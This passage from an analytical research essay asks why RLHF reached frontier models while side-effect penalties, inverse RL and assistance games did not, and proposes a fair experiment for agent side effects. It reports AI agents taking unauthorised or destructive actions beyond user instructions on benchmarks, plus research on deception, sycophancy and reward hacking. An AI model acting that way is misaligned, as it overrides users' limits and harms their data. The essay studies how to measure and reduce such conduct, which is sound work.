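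A method may also carry over more easily if it needs no detailed model of the human. We can score each method by how many assumptions about people it must make before it sees any data. Side-effect penalties make none, preference-based RL and inverse RL each need a formula for noisy choices, and assistance games need something close to a simulated person. This plausibly explains why assistance games were slow to leave small environments. But it also implies that side-effect penalties should have carried over most easily, and they are the method people most often cite as having stayed in gridworlds.

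### A sponsor with large models

The remaining feature is having a sponsor, loosely defined as a developer of the method who works at a laboratory that trains some of the largest models of the time. Preference-based RL had one, but so did side-effect penalties, through Krakovna at DeepMind. Inverse RL also had one by 2024, when researchers at Google DeepMind tried it on PaLM 2.

On a stricter definition, the sponsor must also plan to use the method on the laboratory's large models and be able to get the people and computing to do so. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* reports that after the Atari work, Christiano planned to finish a language-model version at OpenAI in the first half of 2018. Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on the GPT models, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 with LSTMs, an older kind of network, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale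 up.

The project survived because other people kept joining it, while side-effect penalties had no comparable succession of researchers. Geoffrey Irving arrived in mid-2017 with a stronger conviction that language was the right domain, and in 2018 he started the larger team that finished the first version in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Jan Leike took over from Christiano in 2021. Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort to use the results in products.

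Only preference-based RL clearly meets the strict definition. The strict definition fits the record, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loose definition didn't fit and someone who knows the outcome can nearly always tighten a definition until it does.

A committed sponsor may be necessary for a method to carry over, but it isn't enough. Irving came to OpenAI wanting to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, and Christiano hoped to have a prototype of iterated amplification on language models around the end of 2018. The same people at the same laboratory supported all three methods, but only RLHF became standard.

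| Feature | Preference-based RL | Side-effect penalties | Inverse RL | Assistance games | Case that tells against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs only outputs and judgments | Yes | No | Yes, for text | No | TAMER and COACH had it; automatic checks often lack it |
| Makes the product better | Yes | Not visibly | Yes, with good examples | Probably | Assistance games |
| Benefit grows with capability | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | RLHF itself |
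| Low cost beside training | No in 2017, yes later | 22% in SafeLife | Yes, beside pretraining | Unknown | Deep TAMER |
| No detailed model of the human | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Side-effect penalties |
| Committed sponsor with large models | Yes | No | None known | None known | Debate |

### Features that come together

Two features are confounded when the available cases don't let us separate their effects. Unlike side-effect penalties, preference-based RL needs only outputs, visibly improves the product and has a committed sponsor. Any one of these differences, or any combination, could explain the difference in outcome. The famous contrast between these two methods is therefore about the least informative comparison among the four.

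Inverse RL is a better comparison because it is similar to RLHF. Both work from text, can improve a product and rely on a simple assumption about human choice. Those three shared features can't explain why developers use RLHF on frontier models and apparently don't use full inverse RL. The two methods differ in sponsorship, and inverse RL also has a substitute that takes fewer resources, supervised fine-tuning. The six features leave out the strength of a method's nearest substitute, which may matter as much as any of them.

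The features also cause one another. A method that needs only text is easy to try on a language model, early results attract a sponsor, and the sponsor pays for software that makes the next experiment easier. Irving's team had to build much of its own infrastructure because it was working at the same time as the team behind GPT-2. After that work was done, RLHF would have seemed to take little effort, partly because it had a sponsor. A side-effect penalty with a determined backer at a large laboratory would help separate merit from sponsorship, but there is no public record of one.

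### How often small gains survive in ordinary machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem with new architectures. They have collected many published improvements, tested them all in the same way and counted how many still worked, which alignment researchers mostly haven't done.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. The researchers rebuilt the changes around a model with 223 million parameters and tested them on predicting text, understanding language, summarising, answering questions and translating. Most gave no meaningful improvement. To check that mistakes in their own code weren't the cause, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review it. The six who replied all confirmed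 that the code was correct.

The modifications that did help were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple formula that each unit in a network applies to its input), or changes that made the model larger or slower. The others came from the codebase that Fedus and colleagues used for their tests. The explanation for this last group may be similar to the sponsor explanation for RLHF. An idea may do well in a codebase because the same people created both, and someone who sees only the result will credit the idea.

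Fedus and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which might have been unfair to designs that need different ones. They therefore tried 25 configurations of one such design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its original result. The better one reduced its error from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with newer modifications and larger models. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each of 19 modifications, using identical settings and about 23 billion tokens per model, and averaged each model's accuracy over 12 benchmarks. They also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points. Its average accuracy was 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points,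 which indicates how much scores vary by chance.

Six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to do harm and seven made no clear difference. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62%

Two improvements remained after a correction for this. In all three attempts to train one of them, HybridNorm, at 3 billion parameters, the calculation broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The other was the only clear success out of 19 (5%), and it had improved accuracy by only 0.9 points at the smaller size. For the 2021 study, Zhao and colleagues counted about five meaningful improvements out of more than 40.

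The small models still predicted whether a modification would help or hurt. In experiments by Zhao's group, seven modifications that beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters completed training at 3 billion, and all seven beat it again. Two that seriously harmed performance at the smaller size also did so at the larger one. All nine comparisons use a single run of the larger baseline, so an unusually low score on that run would have made every modification look better. But the smallest gain was more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size, so an unlucky baseline run probably doesn't explain the gains.

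The small-scale ranking did not visibly help predict the large-scale one, though seven methods are too few for a precise estimate. Softpick fell from first at 1.2 billion parameters to sixth at 3 billion, while a combination called QK-Norm + GeGLU rose from seventh to first.

The choice of measure also mattered. Sigmoid Attention was only 2.4% worse than the baseline at predicting text, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower.

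The record for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, is similar. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 of them and finds that alternatives to AdamW, the standard choice, have a much smaller advantage over it than earlier papers claimed. Many of those papers compared methods whose settings had not been tuned well enough. The advantage of even the best alternatives shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast. The experiments stopped at that size, so they don't show whether the advantage disappears in larger models.

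### From architectures to safety methods

Two projects from 2026 bring this kind of test closer to alignment. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's guidance. Scores ran from 0, where the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reached its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days using the best existing methods and reached 0.23 on a strong model with 4 billion parameters. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days.

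Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though it had not been developed for either. It gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic points out that this test covered one idea with a simple scoring method, so it is weak evidence about small-scale alignment research in general. But it does show that a near-perfect score on small models does not guarantee any benefit on a large one.

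A second project had better results over a smaller increase in model size. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) used Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods against ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, they then applied a leading method to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and it still helped in all ten cases.

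The figures of ten out of ten and one out of 19 aren't directly comparable, because the two groups selected their methods differently. Zhao's group reported the outcome of every modification it chose. Chen and colleagues took each method from the top scorers in a search of roughly 150 candidates, choosing the one that did best on a test the search had never used, so they were selecting for methods that generalise. Their result is encouraging for anyone able to run such a search, but it doesn't show how often a typical small-scale idea carries over.

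They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, which comes closer to a sample of ordinary proposals. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. For three of those seven, no human idea both improved the safety scores and preserved the model's general abilities. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so this is better evidence about first attempts than about human ability. But most toy methods begin as first attempts, and many never get a second attempt.

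The project's most striking result came from searching directly on a large model, with no transfer from small ones. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic calls it about 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure. If that ratio refers to the number of examples, the production procedure used around 30 million, so developers will use alignment training that is far less efficient than it could be. If searching on large models becomes routine, fewer methods will need to be tested on toy models first.

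How much this applies to gridworld methods is debatable. Zhao's modifications went from one language model to a slightly larger one, while AUP would have to go from a grid of cells to conversations and office software. That larger jump should put the chance of survival below 5%. But such audits also forbid changes to the method. RLHF reached frontier models only after its developers changed several parts of it, and the 2017 prototype would have failed a strict audit. Allowing such changes should make survival more likely. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the 5% shouldn't be used as a forecast for toy alignment methods.

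A small experiment can often show whether a change helps or hurts in a similar, somewhat larger system, and this is probably the safer result to apply here. Small experiments are much less reliable for picking the best of several promising methods, which is what people need when deciding which toy results to fund.

### Would developers have adopted RLHF anyway?

RLHF's merits explain most of its success if it was bound to be adopted, but the sponsor explains more of it if adoption depended on a few people. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about this in early 2023 in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka found Christiano's modest claims for the method baffling.

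The first disagreement was about how much RLHF adds to supervised tuning. The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human examples and highly rated outputs, and trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Christiano based his view that the difference was modest on these two models. He also thought a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect on the public as ChatGPT did. But the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI said that even models trained by the same method might have used different data.

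Habryka thought RLHF gave a developer much finer control, especially over what a model should never say. Average scores on ordinary tasks would miss this, because companies fear their product's worst behaviour when users try to provoke it. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had just become notorious for being hostile to its users. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was guessing from outside the company. Another participant replied that the training had probably just been poor, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

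The two positions are compatible if RLHF makes little difference to a typical answer but a large difference to the worst one in ten thousand. Comparisons on ordinary prompts would then support Christiano, while a company deciding whether to release a product would act as Habryka expected. Neither had data on rare failures from two models that differed only in whether they were trained with RLHF.

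They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Habryka said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was closer to two and a half years), and that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The author lists support him on this. The 2017 paper had six authors. The 2019 paper, which applied the method to language, had eight, including three of those six: Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown. Amodei and Brown also co-wrote Anthropic's first major RLHF paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). These three milestones at two companies share two authors, so they are closer to one adoption than to three independent ones.

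Christiano answered that someone would certainly have used RLHF sooner or later. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka said that RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence.

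Such teams now exist, and Chalkidis's survey includes Google, Meta and Alibaba. But a company that adopted RLHF after November 2022 had seen ChatGPT succeed, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would have done otherwise. Google trained LaMDA, a conversational model that predates ChatGPT, without RLHF, which is evidence against the idea that every large developer was about to adopt it. This is also consistent with Christiano's view that if people hadn't adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

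Christiano said that he generally gives more weight to fundamentals and Habryka gives more to chance. The evidence on RLHF doesn't settle that disagreement, but it suggests that the date of adoption depended on a small group, and that some kind of training on human judgments would probably have come into use eventually without them.

### Luck, hardware and the models that RLHF needed

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" that a research idea also sometimes succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the central ideas decades before large networks became practical with graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games.

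The failed LSTM prototype suggests something similar for RLHF, which looked unpromising for language in mid-2017. Two years later, much the same idea worked on GPT-2, a Transformer already pretrained to generate text. The team, the software and the amount of pretraining had also changed, so the new architecture doesn't fully explain the success. Still, a record made in 2017 would have listed RLHF for language as tried and failed.

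Large language models suit RLHF particularly well because scoring an answer takes one pass through the reward model. A side-effect penalty such as AUP might have to run a copy of a company's software, which is much slower. If developers had built detailed simulators before good language models, AUP might have been the easier method to try.

But "lottery" may be a poor description of the fit between RLHF and large models, because RLHF's sponsors may have influenced which machines were available. Amodei has said, in a conversation with other founders of Anthropic, that OpenAI scaled up its language models because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

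This is a participant's recollection of events several years earlier and should not be taken too literally. Amodei called it the whole reason for scaling, but he agreed when his colleague Chris Olah added that the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take it seriously. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he described the group that later left OpenAI as believing that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they would need something in addition to scale. He did not present one belief as the reason for the other. The underlying technology also had other origins. The Transformer came from Google, and Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI without any connection to alignment.

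The claimed motive is credible as one of several. Even a partial motive of this kind makes the features harder to separate, because a method can look well suited to large models when its supporters helped build those models with it in mind.

### Forecasts made in advance

The fairest way to test a feature is to check forecasts written down before the results were known. Few such forecasts exist, and their record is mixed. The 2016 forecasts by Amodei and colleagues were only partly right, and Turner and colleagues' forecast for AUP is still untested at scale.

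Christiano was right about what would work, but he now says that his 2017 schedules for RLHF on language models and for the amplification prototype were both too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

His forecast for debate and decomposition (splitting a hard question into easier ones) was off by much more. In the exchange with Habryka, he wrote that he had expected these methods to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized member of the GPT-3 family, and that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. OpenAI never published Curie's size, but outsiders have estimated it at around 7 billion parameters. On that estimate, the methods needed models with about 700 billion parameters, four times the size of GPT-3. Training methods have improved a lot since then, so parameter count is only a rough guide to the capability required.

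An error as large as Christiano's affects how one reads a negative result. A team that tried debate on Curie and saw no benefit could reasonably have dropped it, and a later reader would have classed debate with the methods that don't scale. Christiano thinks the best argument against the impact of his early work is that most of the methods building on RLHF did poorly at GPT-3's scale and began to work only later, so researchers could have left them until the models were ready and spent the time on ideas that work at smaller scale.

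It also suggests a seventh feature, the size of the smallest model on which a method shows any benefit, which might predict more than the other six. RLHF worked on a model with 774 million parameters, which researchers could train in 2019. If Christiano is right, debate needed models that didn't exist when he and Irving began to support it. The two methods shared sponsors, a laboratory and a reliance on human judgments of text, so this difference is a plausible reason for their different outcomes. But the evidence is one comparison and an estimate Christiano made after the fact.

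Full inverse RL can test some of these ideas because nobody knows yet whether frontier developers will adopt it. It works from text, can improve a product, needs only a simple model of human choice, and has already shown benefits on small models. If those features predict adoption, developers should start using it within a few years for tasks with plenty of good examples and no automatic check. If its results hold up on larger models and developers still ignore it, the more likely explanation is sponsors or the strength of cheaper substitutes.

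## What a fair comparison requires

Developers' choices can show which methods suit them. Finding out whether a neglected method is actually worse requires comparing the methods directly, on terms that don't decide the result in advance. The usual contrast between RLHF and side-effect penalties fails nearly every condition one might set for a fair comparison, although some of those conditions are debatable.

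### The same job

Preference-based RL teaches an agent a goal. A side-effect penalty limits the damage an agent does while pursuing a goal that came from somewhere else. The penalty is subtracted from a task reward, so it can't work without one. The two methods do different jobs, and a developer could use both on the same model, so it makes little sense to ask which of them won.

A funder with one grant to give has to choose between the two lines of research even if they do different jobs. To compare them, the funder needs an outcome that matters for both, such as the damage each would prevent per dollar. Adoption is unsuitable because a company that wants a more helpful chatbot has a reason to adopt RLHF and hardly any reason to adopt a penalty.

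### A comparable starting point

The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. The gridworlds had only dozens of states, and Turner and colleagues add that these environments were predictable, came in a handful of preset layouts, and had side effects that appeared immediately. Success in such small gridworlds is weaker evidence for a method than success on Atari.

It is fairer to compare preference learning and penalties at the same stage, setting Akrour's two test problems beside the gridworlds and Atari beside SafeLife. Both methods looked promising at both stages. Matching the starting points would hide a real weakness if penalties started small because they couldn't work anywhere larger. This is partly true of relative reachability, which takes a lot of computation in a large world, but preference learning started small too.

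### Comparable effort and years

A succession of teams at OpenAI worked on RLHF for language, while the SafeLife test of AUP had three authors, all at Oregon State University. Even the number of years spent on a method can be hard to pin down. Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to both the 2016 CIRL paper and a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues, which called them "hidden-goal MDPs" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step).

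Nobody can rerun history with equal budgets, so a strict version of this condition would rule out every historical comparison. A weaker version requires only that we compare methods after similar amounts of work, even if that work happened at different times. In mid-2017, after one prototype, RLHF for language looked like a failure. There is no public record of anyone putting even that much work into training a large language model with AUP.

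### The same measure and the same unit

A comparison must apply the same definition of success to every method. If methods with different jobs need different measures, the comparison can report both measures for both methods, including the damage an RLHF agent does and the usefulness of an agent trained with a penalty. Turner and colleagues did this in SafeLife, reporting reward and side effects for every agent.

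A fair comparison also has to compare a technique with a technique or a family with a family. Holding a method to its first published version seems too strict, since researchers are supposed to improve their methods. But if one method is allowed to change, the others should be too. RLHF still counted as RLHF after Ziegler's group dropped the ensemble, so AUP should still count as AUP if researchers replace its learned values with scores from other models, as Overman and Bayati did for agents already in use.

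### Counting every method that entered

Medical researchers have a rule that patients who drop out of a trial still count in its results. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to 100 people, and 40 stop taking it because it makes them ill. Of the 60 who continue, 45 (75%) recover. Of the 40 who stop, 5 recover. The recovery rate among everyone prescribed the drug is therefore 50%.

An intention-to-treat analysis uses the 50% figure, because it compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they finished the course. People who can tolerate a drug for months were probably healthier to begin with, so the 75% figure overstates how well it works.

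A fair comparison of alignment methods counts every method that somebody set out to scale, including those whose teams gave up halfway. This count suits a funder who wants to know what usually comes of backing ideas like these, because losing funding is one of the possible outcomes. It is unfair as a measure of how good an idea was, because it counts a team's loss of funding against the idea.

### Methods that nobody finished testing

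Survival analysis is better suited to estimating how good an idea might have been. Suppose a patient moves abroad in good health after three years in a study. The researchers know that she lived at least three years but not how long she lived in total, so they call her record censored at three years. They use those three years and assume that afterwards she did about as well as the patients who stayed. Treating her as dead from the day she left would be wrong, and leaving her out would waste three years of information.

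Here the event is transfer, and a method is censored when people stop working on it before a full trial. Suppose five methods all start in the same year.

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Transferred in year 2 |
| B | Its team left in year 3, before any full trial |
| C | Transferred in year 4 |
| D | Still in small experiments in year 5 |
| E | Had a full trial in year 6 and failed |

Of the three methods with a full trial (A, C and E), two transfer within four years, or 67%. An intention-to-treat count includes all five methods, which lowers the share to two out of five, or 40%.

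Survival analysis also includes all five, but it doesn't record B as a failure. When B's team left, C, D and E were still in progress, and one of those three transferred in the following year. B therefore counts as a third of a success:

(1 + 1 + ⅓) / 5 = 47%

D and E need no such estimate, because people were still working on them after year 4 and neither had transferred by then.

If people work on a method for fifteen years without a transfer, censoring still counts those years as evidence against a quick transfer. Supporters therefore can't quite use censoring to protect any idea forever by calling it untested, as critics of toy research may suspect they can. The weak point is the assumption that abandoned methods had the same prospects as the rest.

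### The four methods

The table applies the conditions to preference-based RL and each of the other three methods.

| Condition | Side-effect penalties | Inverse RL | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | No | Yes | Partly, since the assistant must also decide when to ask or act |
| Comparable starting point | Not in gridworlds; roughly in SafeLife | Yes, in the work on text | Not before 2025; roughly in Minecraft |
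| Comparable effort | No | No | No |
| Same measure | Not in the usual contrast | Feasible, as people can compare the answers | Not yet, since AssistanceZero had no RLHF rival |
| Same unit | No, a family against one technique | Depends on whether supervised fine-tuning counts as inverse RL | Depends on whether RLHF counts as an assistance game |
| Every attempt counted | No | No | No |
| Status on frontier models | Censored | Censored, with good results on smaller models | Censored |

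The comparison with inverse RL comes closest to being fair. Both methods teach a goal to the same kind of model, and a researcher could give each the same number of expert hours, used for demonstrations in inverse RL and for comparisons in the other method.

Two narrower comparisons are also fair because each was made within a single experiment. AUP caused fewer side effects than plain PPO in SafeLife, and AssistanceZero built more of the house than PPO did in Minecraft. We can't infer from either result how the method would do against RLHF. We can compare RLHF and side-effect penalties only on adoption, which isn't enough to rank the two methods.

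### Whether abandonment is evidence

The strongest objection to requiring equal effort is that unequal effort may itself be evidence. Researchers know their own methods well and abandon the ones that look unpromising. If so, a comparison that requires equal effort ignores what they learned.

How much their leaving tells us depends on how often they would also have left a good method. Suppose half of all toy methods would work at scale. If researchers abandon 90% of the bad methods and 30% of the good ones, the chance that an abandoned method is bad is

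0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose the whole field is moving to language models, and researchers abandon 90% of the bad methods and 80% of the good ones. The chance that an abandoned method is bad is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, barely more than the 50% before they left.

When researchers abandon a method, we can infer that it is unpromising if they ran experiments that could have gone well, saw them go badly, and would otherwise have kept working on it. The inference is stronger if several groups gave up independently, but a second researcher who left because the first one did adds no evidence. The inference is circular if the only sign that a method is unpromising is its lack of results, because we should expect few results when few people are working on it.

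The history of RLHF shows how the inference can fail. Before 2017, many researchers stayed away from RLHF because they thought it was impractical. By this reasoning, their absence would have counted against it, yet it was the only one of the four methods to become standard.

Side-effect penalties are an intermediate case. The departures of Turner and a second impact-measure researcher are some evidence against the method, but no failed experiment prompted Turner's, and the field was changing direction at the time. In the five-method example, this would be a reason to count B as somewhat less than a third of a success, but more than zero.

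A good reason for abandoning a method can also stop applying. In 2020, a language model had no obvious state of the world for a side-effect penalty to measure. A developer who runs an agent in a sandbox, a sealed copy of real software, can now copy the files and mailboxes before the run and then compare the agent's version with the untouched copy.

### A fair experiment

A direct test would train several copies of one language-model agent that can already use email, files and a database. Every copy would learn its tasks from human comparisons, since the penalty was never meant to teach a task. The copies would differ only in what the raters see and whether training includes a penalty.

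| | Raters see only the requested result | Raters also see every other change |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Preference training alone | Preference training with damage shown |
| Penalty | Side-effect penalty | Both together |

Without the damage-shown arm, a win for the penalty would be hard to interpret, because raters in the ordinary arm can't object to a deleted file they never hear about. *RLHS* (2025) offers a model for this arm: it proposes that raters judge a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of what happened to the user who took it, and compares this with the usual immediate feedback. In a sandbox, the record of changes is real, and a simulation could add later consequences, such as a colleague looking for the deleted file the next week.

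Each arm would get the same amount of compute and the same hours of labelling. If a comparison takes two minutes, labellers can make 30,000 in 1,000 hours. If reading the list of changes adds another minute, they can make only 20,000 in the same time. The arm that shows them the damage should get only the smaller number, because the extra reading time is a real drawback of that method.

#### Choosing the penalty

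A cheap option is to penalise the amount of change. *CROCODIL* (2026) does this for a model that edits code. It measures an edit by D = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), and rewards the model with

1 / (1 + α × D of the model's edit / D of the developer's edit)

Suppose the developer changed 40 characters on 2 lines, so D is 41 × 3 = 123. If α is 1, an edit of the same size earns 0.5. An edit of 80 characters on 4 lines has a D of 405 and earns 0.23. This is a precedent for training a language model with a penalty on change. However, the method relies on knowing how much a person changed to do the same job, which the raters in the other arms would not know. Size is also a poor guide to harm, since deleting one short line from a settings file can take down a website.

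A version closer to AUP would use unrelated office tasks, such as finding last month's invoice, as the auxiliary goals. After each run, the researchers would check how many of 20 such tasks the agent could still complete. If it can complete 16 in an untouched copy of the office but only 12 after its own run, it has lost 4 of the 20, so the penalty is based on 0.2.

If each of these checks takes as much compute as the main task, a training run needs about 21 times as much. The researchers could use the idea that made preference-based RL practical and train a network to predict the result. Checking only one run in 20 would then reduce the average to about twice the compute of a run without checks, excluding the small amount the network uses. With a fixed compute budget, the penalty arm would still get only about half as many runs, so its advocates might prefer the cruder measure.

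The penalty's weight should rise slowly during training. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong early penalties on tool use can teach a model to avoid tools altogether, a failure like that of the SafeLife agents that stopped moving.

#### Outcomes and predictions

The main outcome should be safe completion, the share of tasks in which the agent does what the user asked and makes no unauthorised change. An agent that does nothing causes no damage but scores zero. Researchers should also report completion and damage separately, along with irreversible changes and how often the agent asks a question when the request was clear.

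Researchers should specify the outcome before training begins and analyse the results by intention to treat, which means including every trained model in the average. If the penalty makes one copy of the model stop using tools entirely, that copy still counts. Each arm needs several training runs because two runs of the same method can differ by chance, and testing one trained model on more tasks won't reveal that difference.

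Someone who thinks penalties were rightly neglected should predict that showing raters the damage removes most of it, and that adding a penalty only reduces the number of tasks completed. A defender of penalties should predict that raters would fix the kinds of damage they saw in training, while the penalty would also reduce kinds that never came up, so the arm that combines both would do best on unfamiliar tools. The absence of that advantage would seriously weaken the main argument for a general penalty.

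Preference training alone might also do so little damage that neither addition matters. This would support the view that a model that understands ordinary requests has little need for a penalty. However, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included an action the user had not authorised, which suggests that present models still need one.

The experiment should also include two simpler baselines. The first is further supervised fine-tuning. *Small agents should know what their tools do* took a fine-tuned model and continued its training with direct preference optimisation or with objectives that suppress bad actions. None of these methods beat a control that received more supervised fine-tuning instead. The second baseline is a prompt. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested one that made models ask for confirmation. It cut unauthorised actions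 by 52% to 71% in three models, but they completed 13 to 17 percentage points fewer of their goals. A new training method should improve on these results.

### Keeping the test from favouring one side

An environment favours the penalty if every change outside the task is bad. This helped the simple penalty in the SafeLife tasks where nothing moved by itself. The test therefore needs jobs that require large changes, such as removing thousands of duplicate records. An environment favours preference training if raters have already seen the kinds of damage that appear in the test, so some tools and kinds of damage should appear only in the final test.

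Each task should come in two versions, one that states what the user has agreed to and one that doesn't, because a test that always spells out the limits could make all four arms look equally safe. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included such a statement. The agent never went beyond its instructions when the statement was included, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it was left out.

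The software around the model can matter even more. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several agent programs, and its rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. Programs that stop to ask the user had low rates for every model. All four arms should run in the same program, preferably one that doesn't ask so often that unauthorised actions become too rare to compare.

Qu and colleagues also check each task before including it. They run a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent on the task, and keep it only if the overeager agent sets off traps that the cautious one avoids. They also confirm that an agent can finish the job without setting off any trap. This removes tasks that could not show a difference between the methods.

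Researchers should not choose tasks based on whether the preference-only agent failed them. Suppose that agent causes damage on one kind of task half the time, by chance. If the researchers keep only the tasks where it did, an equally careless agent will cause damage on about half of them and look much better.

Finally, people who invented neither method should build the test, but each method's inventors should check its code. These checks are worthwhile because, in the first round of experiments for *Small agents should know what their tools do*, three errors in scaling the training loss made the preference and suppression methods fail without warning.

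### Benchmarks that could serve

SABench, the benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, is probably the best choice for the final test. Its tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each one lists the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions, checks whether the agent reached the goal, and separately checks for changes that aren't on the list. In 45 tasks the request is ambiguous, and the right response is to ask. Models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. The benchmark also tracks unnecessary questions, so an agent can't do well by always asking.

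The list of authorised changes is strict, and people don't always agree with it. When three outside annotators checked it, a majority reached a clear verdict on 78 possible changes and agreed with the program on 72 of them, but the annotators couldn't settle some others. SABench is also rather small, with 201 tasks that are variations on 47 templates. Telling a damage rate of 15% from one of 10% takes nearly 700 independent tasks per arm, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving every arm the same tasks would help, but small differences would probably remain undetectable without a second benchmark.

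*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes 150 coding tasks, each with one automatic test for success and another for a particular harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can safely run more than once. An agent can meet the second requirement by emptying the source file, which the user didn't ask for. Four frontier models completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm.

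Chen and colleagues adjusted existing tasks until a weaker agent succeeded and caused harm, then chose the best 150 from 1,046 such cases, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. This selection is acceptable for comparing the four arms as long as the agent in the experiment played no part in choosing the tasks. The harm tests check only the final state, so they miss an agent that opens private files to everyone and later closes them again. They also check for only one harm per task. A penalty might therefore prevent damage that the benchmark doesn't record.

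*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 coding runs. It steers each agent towards the scenarios that most often make that agent misbehave. The four arms would therefore face different tests, which rules the method out for the final comparison. It would be more useful for finding situations to use in training.

EffectWorld, the simulated office in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, is a good setting for the training itself. Every tool has a label showing whether it only calculates, reads, writes or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. EffectWorld also has an online shop whose tools never appear in training, so it can be used to test the defender's prediction about unfamiliar tools. In the original experiments, efficient tool use carried over to the shop, but the habit of asking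 before an irreversible action carried over only partly, so one of the four arms could improve on that result.
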